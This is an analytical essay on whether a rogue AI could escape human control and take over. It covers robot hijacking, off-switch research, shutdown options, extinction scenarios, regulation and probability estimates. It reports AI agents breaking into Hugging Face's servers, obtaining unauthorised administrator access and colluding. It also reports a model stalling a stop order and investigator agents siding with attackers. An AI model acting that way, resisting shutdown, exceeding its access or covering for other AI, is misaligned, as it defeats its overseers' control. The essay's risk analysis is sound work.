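Far more speculatively, AI systems might not need robots or large factories. Cotra imagines systems that are much more intelligent than any person and that direct laboratory research until they can make tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Planned Obsolescence suggests that these machines might eventually resemble bacteria, run the AI's computations and reproduce within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

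Small organisms can multiply very quickly. According to Forethought, some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. But machines that replaced an industrial economy would have to do more than copy themselves. They would also have to build computers and power supplies, or take over their functions, and respond to instructions. Nobody has built such machines, so there is no production trend to extrapolate.

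Lee accepts that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some solution, but thinks it might take decades to develop. Cotra replies that nobody can confidently put the chance very low, because nobody knows how quickly such an AI could invent new technology. That uncertainty is a reason not to treat robot production as an absolute limit, but it isn't evidence that self-copying machines will arrive soon. For the next 10 years, the humanoid forecasts are far better supported.

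### Networked robots before self-sufficiency

Robots could do a great deal of harm while people still built and repaired them. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper for RAND, that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving an attacker, which might be a criminal, a hostile state or an AI system out of control. The attacker would not need to build any robots, because customers would already have bought them and installed them in homes, streets and workplaces.

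The danger comes from combining AGI, which could make it much easier to break into many machines at once, with robots that can move around and handle objects, and so could carry out a wide range of orders. Vermeer and colleagues compare a hijacked robot to an insider threat, a trusted employee who turns against an employer. One attacker might use a household robot to assault its owner, while a state or a misaligned AI could coordinate thousands of robots.

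Their most detailed scenario is an attack on the neighbouring ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks. Other vehicles block the roads to keep out the emergency services, and driverless locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of America's container shipping. Repairs might also be slow if robots had replaced many of the skilled repair workers, because nobody would trust the robots to do the work.

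The RAND paper presents its scenario as an illustration and does not estimate its probability. The attackers would need to obtain a lot of explosives, control several unrelated kinds of machine and keep the preparations secret. Most robots now in use could contribute little. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that a hijacked Roomba is much less dangerous than a hijacked humanoid. But none of the attacking machines would have to mine quartz, make chips or last more than a day, so this danger could arrive many years before self-sufficient AI.

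Vermeer and colleagues recommend that makers give each robot only the strength, sensors and computing power its job requires. They list possible rules, including software updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station, no wireless signals except from approved controllers, and a safe way to shut down. They would ban all civilian sales of armed robots with AGI. They admit that most restrictions would make robots less useful, and that inspectors would struggle to check so many machines.

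Some of these rules would be hard for current products to follow. Google's latest robot model runs on cloud servers, so the robots that use it need a constant connection. Anyone who controlled the servers could reach every one of those robots at once.

Specialised robots would reduce both dangers. If Lee is right that companies will mostly buy robots for particular jobs, each robot will be less useful to a hijacker, and people will still be needed for the work between those jobs. A successful general-purpose humanoid would give a hijacker a more capable robot and bring machines closer to running without people.

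## Whether people could stop such a system

People could in principle stop an AI system by switching it off, as long as it depends on them for electricity and repairs. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a 1951 radio talk in which the mathematician Alan Turing imagined controlling intelligent machines by "turning off the power at strategic moments". But a machine may have a reason to interfere with its off switch, and people may be unable or unwilling to use the switch in time.

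### Training a machine to accept interruption

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper by Orseau and Armstrong of Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, describes how a robot could learn to avoid being shut down. In its example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work is then worth only about 0.5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. In the same way, a robot that loses points whenever someone presses its off button could learn to disable the button.

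"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes treating an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, not as part of its task. The robot should then keep learning as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Some learning methods already work this way. Q-learning scores an action by the best that could follow it, so an interruption does not make the action look worse. A related method, Sarsa, scores an action by what the robot actually did next, including any interruptions, so it needs a small change.

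The proofs assume that the developers gave the robot the right goal, and for these methods they guarantee good behaviour only in the long run, after the robot has tried every action many times. Today's agents are language models that can reason about a shutdown they have never experienced, so the work is now mostly of historical interest. It is still relevant that Orseau and Armstrong wanted the button to work only in ways the designers had specified, for example through a digitally signed message. When Azarm and colleagues ordered GPT-5.2 to stop work, it asked for signed credentials, and the system had none.

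### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for conditions in which a machine would have an incentive to let people switch it off. In their game, a robot has the goal of doing what is best for a person, but is uncertain how much the person would value the result of a particular action. It can act without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

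Suppose the action has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40 percent chance of being worth −20. The person knows which is true.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | +10 | 0 | +6 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot that aims to do what a person wants never loses by letting that person decide whether to block its action, provided the person is perfectly rational. They also proved that the robot gains by deferring whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad, because the person blocks the action only when it is bad.

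The robot gains nothing by waiting once it is certain what the action is worth. If it is sure the action is worth 10, acting and waiting are both worth 10. If it also expects the person to block good actions by mistake one time in ten, waiting is worth only 9, so the robot expects to do better by disabling the switch. It would disable the switch even if it was wrong and the action was really worth −20.

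An uncertain robot still benefits from waiting for a person's decision even if the person makes many more mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 14e, which stays above zero until the person is wrong about 43 percent of the time. But a machine should not always defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the toddler an off switch.

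Later work found that whether an AI defers to a person also depends on who knows more. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an AI that observes everything the person observes has no incentive to defer, and simple attempts to create that incentive, such as giving the person more information, can make the AI defer less. A system like Skynet, connected to every sensor its operators use, would nearly meet that condition.

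The game also assumes that the robot has the same goal as the person. That is a good design, but current training doesn't reliably produce it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to satisfy an automated scorer. An agent like that would learn nothing useful about its goal from a person's decision to switch it off, and would treat the decision only as an obstacle.

### Cutting the power

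People can cut off the electricity to a machine that does not follow instructions. The most capable models run on specialised chips in large data centres, which are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling. Only a few companies can make the chips, so a rogue system could not easily replace the ones it lost. OpenAI was able to stop its agents in July 2026 because they were running on its own computers.

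A system would be much harder to stop if copies of it were running elsewhere. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres. A rogue AI could also try to copy itself to every server it could reach. The largest models need several specialised chips for each copy, so they could not run on ordinary home computers, but an escaped model could break into suitable servers or rent them with stolen money.

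The people in charge might also hesitate to shut the system down. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes how AI agents are becoming part of complex economic, technical and social systems. If hospitals, banks and power companies all relied on one model, shutting it down would do immediate and certain harm, while people might still only suspect that leaving it on was dangerous.

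People might not know who or what was attacking them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the US president's top security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if AI agents had spread as widely as in the scenario. The players wanted faster analysis of attacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan made before any crisis. The July incident makes the difficulty of identifying the attacker look realistic, since OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

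### Last resorts

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three extreme measures that the United States could conceivably take alone, at short notice, against an AI that had spread around the world:

- **Nuclear explosions in space.** The electromagnetic pulse from each one could damage electronics on the ground. But the pulse would be strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse tenfold, so data centres might survive while the public grid failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike.
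- **Shutting down the internet.** This could slow the AI's spread and disrupt its coordination, but the network has many alternative routes, and people depend on it too.
- **Releasing a specialised AI to hunt the rogue one.** Nobody knows whether this would work against a sophisticated opponent, and the hunter might itself escape control.

Vermeer concluded that none of these was likely to be reliable and that preventing such a situation was far more important. Vermeer was considering an extreme case, an AI that could already survive without human maintainers, and deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to particular data centres. Those measures would have a much better chance against a system that still needed human workers, provided that people found every copy of it.

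### Could it kill everyone?

Even an AI that nobody could stop might be unable to exterminate humanity. Vermeer's team at RAND studied this question earlier in 2025. According to Scientific American, the researchers began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it.

The RAND researchers examined nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the climate. They found no plausible route to extinction through nuclear weapons but could not rule out engineered disease, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). Deliberate heating with powerful greenhouse gases came closest to disproving the hypothesis because it could make the planet uninhabitable, although it was unclear how AI would play a key part in this.

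None of these outcomes could happen by accident. Each would require an AI that aimed to cause human extinction and could keep operating without people. The team acknowledged that combining several methods could be more dangerous than using any one alone, because a collapsed society would be less able to survive the next disaster.

Vermeer opposed halting AI development over such an uncertain danger. The team's recommendations included reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance, all of which would also protect people from one another.

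Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI would probably take control first. It would then have no need to hurry, and could order some people to kill others or trick them into doing so. This is a good reason not to treat the RAND study as evidence against an AI takeover, since the study did not set out to assess one. But the objection assumes that the takeover has already succeeded, and people would have their best chance of stopping the system before then.

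### AI against AI

People who doubt that a rogue AI could win often point out that its opponents would have AI too. Defenders would also start with most of the chips and money, and with legal control of the networks. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* argues that a society that could stop a hostile superintelligence while it was trying to do harm would also be safe from a criminal, a rogue state or an AI company that used an obedient one to seize power. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) called for investment across governments and industry to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out.

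The investigation of the Hugging Face attack tested a small part of this idea. The outside investigators used AI agents to do much of their reading, at a cost equivalent to $400,000. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that these agents sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents they were investigating. One did not clearly identify an attacker's use of stolen credentials as malicious. A second suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", meaning the message board where the attacking agents had planned the attack.

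The investigators could not have got through the records without AI, and they noticed its mistakes, so Albergotti goes too far in concluding that defensive AI fell short in a real test. The analysis agents were also studying an attack that was over rather than defending a network. Still, such mistakes would be more dangerous during an attack, when people would have less time to check the AI's output.

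A defensive AI has to be trustworthy as well as capable. If it comes from the same family as the rogue system, it may share its fault, and the two may cooperate, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents did. A weaker model that people understand better might be a safer monitor, but only if the system it monitors is not much more capable. Ajeya Cotra told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, that relying on more secure test environments alone was a "losing battle". She said agents would be much more capable in six months and would search for new holes if they had the same goals. The evidence so far suggests that defensive AI can help detect a breakout but is a poor substitute for models that would not attempt one.

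### What companies have promised

The best time to stop a rogue system is before it leaves its developer, but most checks on AI companies in the United States are voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, a document that names dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the company intends to have in place before its models reach them. Each company writes its own framework, decides whether a model has reached one of those capabilities, and can revise the framework later.

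The federal government's review of new models is voluntary too. In June, President Trump ordered a system for examining frontier models before their public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). More than three months later, the government had not published the framework for these reviews, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). A review before release would also have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because those agents mostly used an unreleased model.

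Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. The accord covers training as well as release. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: controls on what models can do, including hacking; an internal team to check the controls; an outside auditor; and an independent committee of the company's board.

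On December 3 the White House announced dates for some of these steps. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committees review compliance by the end of January.

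Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and a clean audit may mean less at one company than at another.

### What the law requires

California and the European Union have binding rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. The framework must also address risks from models that a company uses only internally. A violation can cost up to $1 million, which is a small sum for any of these companies. The law does not require companies to get the state's permission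 before training or releasing a model.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, and the European Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. These powers give the Commission much more influence over products than over an experiment inside an American company's data centre.

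In early 2025, RAND asked 24 American specialists to assess 11 types of legal and policy measure against AI catastrophes. They had limited optimism about most of the measures and became more sceptical over three rounds of questions, according to RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed making much stricter checks compulsory, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, the government could block unsafe ones, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with "employee-like access". A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before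 using a powerful new model to develop its successor, which would limit how quickly AI could improve itself.

Congress has not enacted these proposals. If it did, they would apply long before a product reaches customers, including the period when the July incident began. Evaluators inside OpenAI might have recognised the importance of the agents' message board in May, although OpenAI's own staff saw it and did not.

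David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column, quotes his argument that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses that make many small custom models cannot. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* also questions how independent the evaluators would be. It reports that Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, and that METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic.

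The cost argument is strong against rules that apply to every model, but much weaker against rules limited to the few companies that train the most powerful ones. Concern about the evaluators is harder to dismiss, because an auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. The Accord has the same weakness. Public funding, or a regulator that assigned the auditors, would address this problem better than abandoning outside checks.

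Others think the plan is too weak. Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

When Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, Sacks wrote "Go ahead," according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. He argued that the leading companies need nobody's permission to slow down and already face heavy liability if their models cause damage. Anthropic has since delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But a company that slows down alone gives its competitors time to catch up, and it cannot make them take the same precautions.

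## How likely the whole chain is

A company that slows down accepts a definite loss to avoid an uncertain catastrophe, so it matters how likely the catastrophe is. One way to estimate this is to divide the catastrophe into steps, judge how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply those probabilities.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of this kind while working at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) covers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy.

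| By 2070 | Chance, if the rows above are true | Chance that everything so far is true |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
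| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be | 95% | 5.1% |

The answer is about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised it to more than 10 percent.

Small disagreements about the individual probabilities change the total a lot. Someone who thinks safe systems are very hard to build and people would be bad at containing unsafe ones might double both 40 percent figures, which raises the total to 21 percent. Cutting both to 10 percent instead lowers it to 0.3 percent. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates for the premises gave totals from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

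Some of the uncertainty has gone since 2021. Companies clearly have strong incentives to build AI agents, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face could plan and hack, although METR had found agents weak at strategic judgement. Treating the first two premises as certain and keeping Carlsmith's other figures gives a probability of just under 10 percent. But those figures should probably change too. Capable systems have arrived with more than 40 years of Carlsmith's period left, which leaves more time for things to go wrong and less time for researchers to prepare than he expected.

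Carlsmith's estimate also covers more than a Skynet scenario. It includes AI systems from any number of developers, which could gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling valuable services. A scenario in which one company's system starts a war and can then survive without people is only one of the ways this could happen, so its probability must be lower than his estimate.

### Whether multiplying gives a fair answer

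In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages. Even odds at each stage gave Trump about a 2 percent chance, but he won. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for more than two decades, calls this kind of mistake the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". People are rarely comfortable calling a step almost certain, so adding steps lowers the overall estimate. Six steps at 80 percent each give 26 percent, and twenty give about 1 percent, even if the extra steps only describe the same events in more detail.

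The steps also tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of three steps toward catastrophe has an 80 percent chance, and if it is easy, each has a 20 percent chance. Each step then has a 50 percent chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5 percent. The actual chance of all three happening is 26 percent, because the first step happening is evidence that control is hard, which makes the others more likely. Carlsmith allows for this by estimating how likely each premise is if the previous ones are true. These estimates are difficult to make because people find it hard to imagine having actually learned that the earlier steps had happened.

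Carlsmith describes the product as a lower bound because a list of premises can leave out other routes to the same result. He thought he might add a percentage point or two for them. One such route was that a company might accidentally deploy a dangerous system that nobody would have found attractive to use. The July 2026 incident resembled this because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

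All three problems suggest that the total is too low, but a detailed story can also seem more likely than it should. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union when the question added that the Soviet Union would first invade Poland. Adding the invasion could only make the outcome less likely, but it gave forecasters a reason for the break. A story about AI agents that hide, recruit other agents and seize an army can seem more likely in the same way. Carlsmith worried that his argument was "a very specific way things could go", and that predictions of this type usually turn out to be wrong. He also noted that most of the people he discussed it with were already worried about AI.

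Using fewer steps doesn't solve the problem. Carlsmith also wrote a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again multiply to about 5 percent. He chose these numbers to be consistent with the longer version, so they aren't an independent check on it. A short list can also hide conditions that a longer one would reveal.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject such estimates altogether. In the title of a 2024 essay, listed in their essay guide *At a glance*, they call probabilities of existential risk from AI "too unreliable to inform policy". A range of 1 to 40 percent is a good reason not to treat 5 percent as a measurement. Estimating is more useful for finding out where people disagree, mostly about how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people could contain unsafe ones.

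### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor also make the fullest argument that people will remain in control, in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool whose effects depend on how people and institutions adopt it, and that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. A normal technology can still be important, and they put electricity and the internet in the same category.

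On speed, they distinguish better AI methods from useful products, and useful products from their adoption. Electric generators were available for nearly 40 years before factories gained much from them, because owners first had to redesign buildings, jobs and management around electricity. Where mistakes have serious consequences, developing the product is also slow. A program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but developers of self-driving cars took more than two decades to go through a similar cycle of driving, collecting data and improving, because they could not safely run bad driving software on the road a million times.

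The argument about power matters more for Skynet. Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment, and attribute most of humanity's power to knowledge and tools. People today have nearly the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate. Better AI is another tool, so it makes the people who use it more powerful. People who fear losing control of AI assume that greater capability will give AI systems power, and that this power will then escape human control. Many safety researchers expect very capable systems to become powerful and try to give them good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead prevent capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

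Ordinary institutions would do much to keep AI under human control. Companies would keep people in charge because mistakes are expensive, and more and more jobs would consist of directing and checking AI. When part of a task needs superhuman speed, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers already automate only that part and leave people in control of the whole.

### The sceptics' revisions in 2026

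Kapoor and Narayanan clarified an important limit of this argument in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Slow adoption holds back AI's effect on jobs, but it does not protect anyone from misuse, because attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. The danger from misuse depends instead on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather strengthen schools, hospitals and power grids than restrict which models companies can release, since freely downloadable models were only months behind the best ones.

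The same limit applies to a rogue AI, because it would also be an attacker. OpenAI's agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers without needing anyone there to adopt them. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to doubt that machines will soon replace the whole economy, but not that agents could break into computers. It does delay giving AI control of armies and power stations, which would make a takeover much easier.

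In *What will be left for us to work on?*, published in July, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is a sudden break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. He argued that even self-improvement would not automatically produce superintelligence, because many obstacles are outside the laboratory. Testing a new medicine, for example, can take thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years, however quickly an AI invents it. He also reported that the accuracy of leading companies' models had risen dramatically over about two years, while their reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability includes doing a task consistently, coping with small changes, recognising one's own failures and avoiding irreversible mistakes. An AI secretly working toward a takeover would need all of these abilities.

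By November the sceptics Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) had announced, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, a research organisation that will measure progress toward AI self-improvement. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and treat alignment as one of many defences against the risks. In their first test of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the agents wrote.

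The last year's progress has partly weakened the sceptical case. The Remote Labor Index shows that the gap between benchmarks and real work has narrowed. But the best agent still fails most of the index's projects, and people still supplied most of the ideas in OpenAI's research, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The last year has done more to weaken the idea of keeping power away from capable systems, because OpenAI's agents obtained administrator access that nobody had meant to give them. OpenAI then cut them off, which supports the view that people can regain control, at least from agents that make little effort to hide.

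### LeCun's doubts

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks, questions whether today's methods can produce human-level AI. He argues that language models will not lead to it because they learn too little about the physical world from text and cannot plan well. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs to develop world models, which learn to predict how a situation will change and what effect an action will have.

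LeCun also denies that an intelligent machine would naturally want power. In a 2019 essay, "Don't Fear the Terminator", he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people's urge to dominate comes from evolution, and that machines have no such history. LeCun wants to build systems that pursue explicit objectives within built-in safety limits.

Software agents are built on language models, and their recent progress is hard to reconcile with a strong version of LeCun's claim about those models. The claim holds up better for physical work, where robots still struggle with a ziplock bag. Even if LeCun is right, the limits of language models may only delay a system like Skynet, because AMI Labs is trying to build what those models lack.

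The point about evolution is a better reply to the film than to researchers, who worry that a machine would seek power as a means to some other goal, which requires no urge to dominate. The built-in limits LeCun proposes could prevent this, but only if engineers can specify them correctly and make them hold in situations nobody foresaw. Carlsmith's premise about building safe systems concerns the same problem.

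### The case that catastrophe is the likely result

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI far better than people at almost every kind of thinking.

They begin with how training can produce unintended goals. They compare it with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provided energy. People then invented sweeteners that satisfy the taste without providing energy. They argue that almost any such mismatch would be fatal in a superintelligence, because very few of its possible goals would be best achieved by a world full of people.

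Yudkowsky and Soares also think engineers could not learn from failure, because their methods would have to work the first time on a system strong enough to take over. They therefore want an international ban on building superintelligence.

They do not think anyone needs to predict the route. A person playing chess against a much stronger program can be confident of losing without predicting any of the moves. If every route leads to the same result, multiplying the chances of the steps in one route greatly underestimates the chance of that result.

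Yudkowsky and Soares differ most here from Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that machines far surpass people at chess but think few real tasks are like it. They believe chance limits how well anyone can do at many tasks, including forecasting, and that people who use AI are already close to that limit. People would also start a real contest with an advantage, because they would own the chips and power stations. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would find ways around such obstacles. This may be true, but their confidence depends heavily on an ability that is hard to test because nobody can describe it.

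The claim that training almost always produces harmful preferences also seems too strong. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model to give ethical advice greatly reduced its misbehaviour in a very different situation. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that none of those models could have taken over, so the result is weak evidence about one that could. That is a reason to be unsure about future systems, but it does not make a bad outcome nearly certain.

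Much of the dispute depends on whether AI will improve itself rapidly. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from a group that forecasts AI progress, predicts that a loop of self-improvement will begin within 2 to 10 years and produce systems so capable that claims about what AI cannot do will no longer matter. Gradual progress would give people many chances to correct mistakes, but if progress is rapid, the slow changes that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on may come too late.

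Carlsmith's premises show how far apart these views are. If building the systems becomes possible and attractive, four premises remain. Someone who gives each of them a 95 percent chance gets a total of 81 percent. Someone who gives 10 percent each to the difficulty of building safe systems and the spread of the damage to all of humanity, and uses Carlsmith's figures for the other two, gets 0.6 percent. Neither camp has published these figures, but they show that people can agree on what AI companies are building and still differ more than a hundredfold in their estimates of the danger.

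### Bengio's argument for caution

Bengio's case requires much less confidence. He argues that companies are training agents that may learn to protect themselves, both by imitating people and by pursuing rewards, and that nobody yet knows how to rule this out. He considers even a 1 percent chance unacceptable because the result could be human extinction. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit laboratory, to develop AI that explains and predicts without having goals of its own. Such a system might also help block dangerous actions by agents.

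Most objections to the larger estimates do not refute this argument, because they show that catastrophe is unlikely but not that it is unlikely enough to ignore. But a small probability of disaster cannot justify every precaution. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a rule needs a stronger justification when it restricts people before any harm has occurred, especially if a less restrictive measure would work. Their example is the American government's attempt to limit encryption software because criminals could use it. The government later dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

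Their preferred alternative is resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Resilience helps against a wide range of attacks, whether by people or AI. It is less adequate against permanent loss of control, the outcome Bengio fears most, because people by definition would not recover from it.

The international review that Bengio chairs, which does not necessarily represent his personal views, calls the choice of when to act an "evidence dilemma". Governments may set ineffective rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. Bengio and colleagues thought progress between now and 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically.

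### Reviews of the evidence

Researchers have also judged the evidence for each part of the argument without calculating an overall probability. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) used claims close to Carlsmith's premises but added one about situational awareness.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured the intended property, covered all of it, and was likely to apply outside the experiment. They settled disagreements by majority vote, then combined the ratings with the direction of each study's findings.

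| Property | Judgement |
|---|---|
| Strategic deception, reward hacking, self-preservation, persuasion, agency, learning the wrong goal | Weakly plausible |
| Copying itself without human help | Speculative, because the two studies disagreed |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible |

Overall, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. The experiments mostly pointed toward danger, but in artificial settings, and no study scored highly on whether its results would apply in real use. The evidence was weak even though the researchers had chosen studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results.

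Uuk and colleagues covered only models available up to the middle of 2025, and some of their judgements already look dated. They doubted that models had situational awareness, partly because a model can repeat memorised facts about itself without recognising its circumstances. More generous scoring could have changed their verdict to weakly plausible. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released later in 2025, did recognise that it was being tested. The Hugging Face attack, which reached real companies' servers, also supplied some of the missing evidence.

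Better evidence about the most dangerous properties may never be available in advance, because collecting it would be too dangerous. Uuk and colleagues therefore warn against treating the lack of realistic evidence as evidence of safety.

A larger group reached a similar view of the immediate problem after a conference in Singapore in May 2026. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies and government safety institutes, agreed on priorities for safety research. They described behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical obstacle to testing AI and an early warning of a possible loss of control. They were also concerned that companies increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, which makes it harder for people to check whether the supervision works.

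The group did not estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Because attempts to prevent harm had already shown gaps, it added resilience to its main areas of research, alongside assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them in use. Narayanan and Kapoor had also been asking for an emphasis on resilience. The group concluded that companies could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, if they had been given stronger reasons to use them.

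## When experts expect the necessary capabilities

Almost nobody forecasts when a system like Skynet will arrive. Forecasters predict when AI will reach milestones, such as being able to do nearly every job, and each milestone is relevant to only some of the six conditions. For example, AI that outperformed people at all office work could probably carry out a long project unsupervised, but it could not repair a power line without a robot. Nobody can predict a date for conflicting goals or a failed human response in the same way, because they may never happen.

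A forecast also depends on what counts as arrival. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three dates: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; later, when it becomes part of widely used products; and later still, when it measurably changes the economy or national security. A rogue deployment needs only the first step. AI control of weapons requires the second, and self-sufficient AI requires robots at work throughout industry. Most forecasts are about the first step, so they are a better guide to rogue deployments than to AI-controlled weapons or self-sufficient AI.

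### The survey of 2,778 researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They answered in October 2023, long before today's agents existed, so the dates they predicted are now mainly of historical interest. But the survey still shows very clearly how much the predictions depend on the question.

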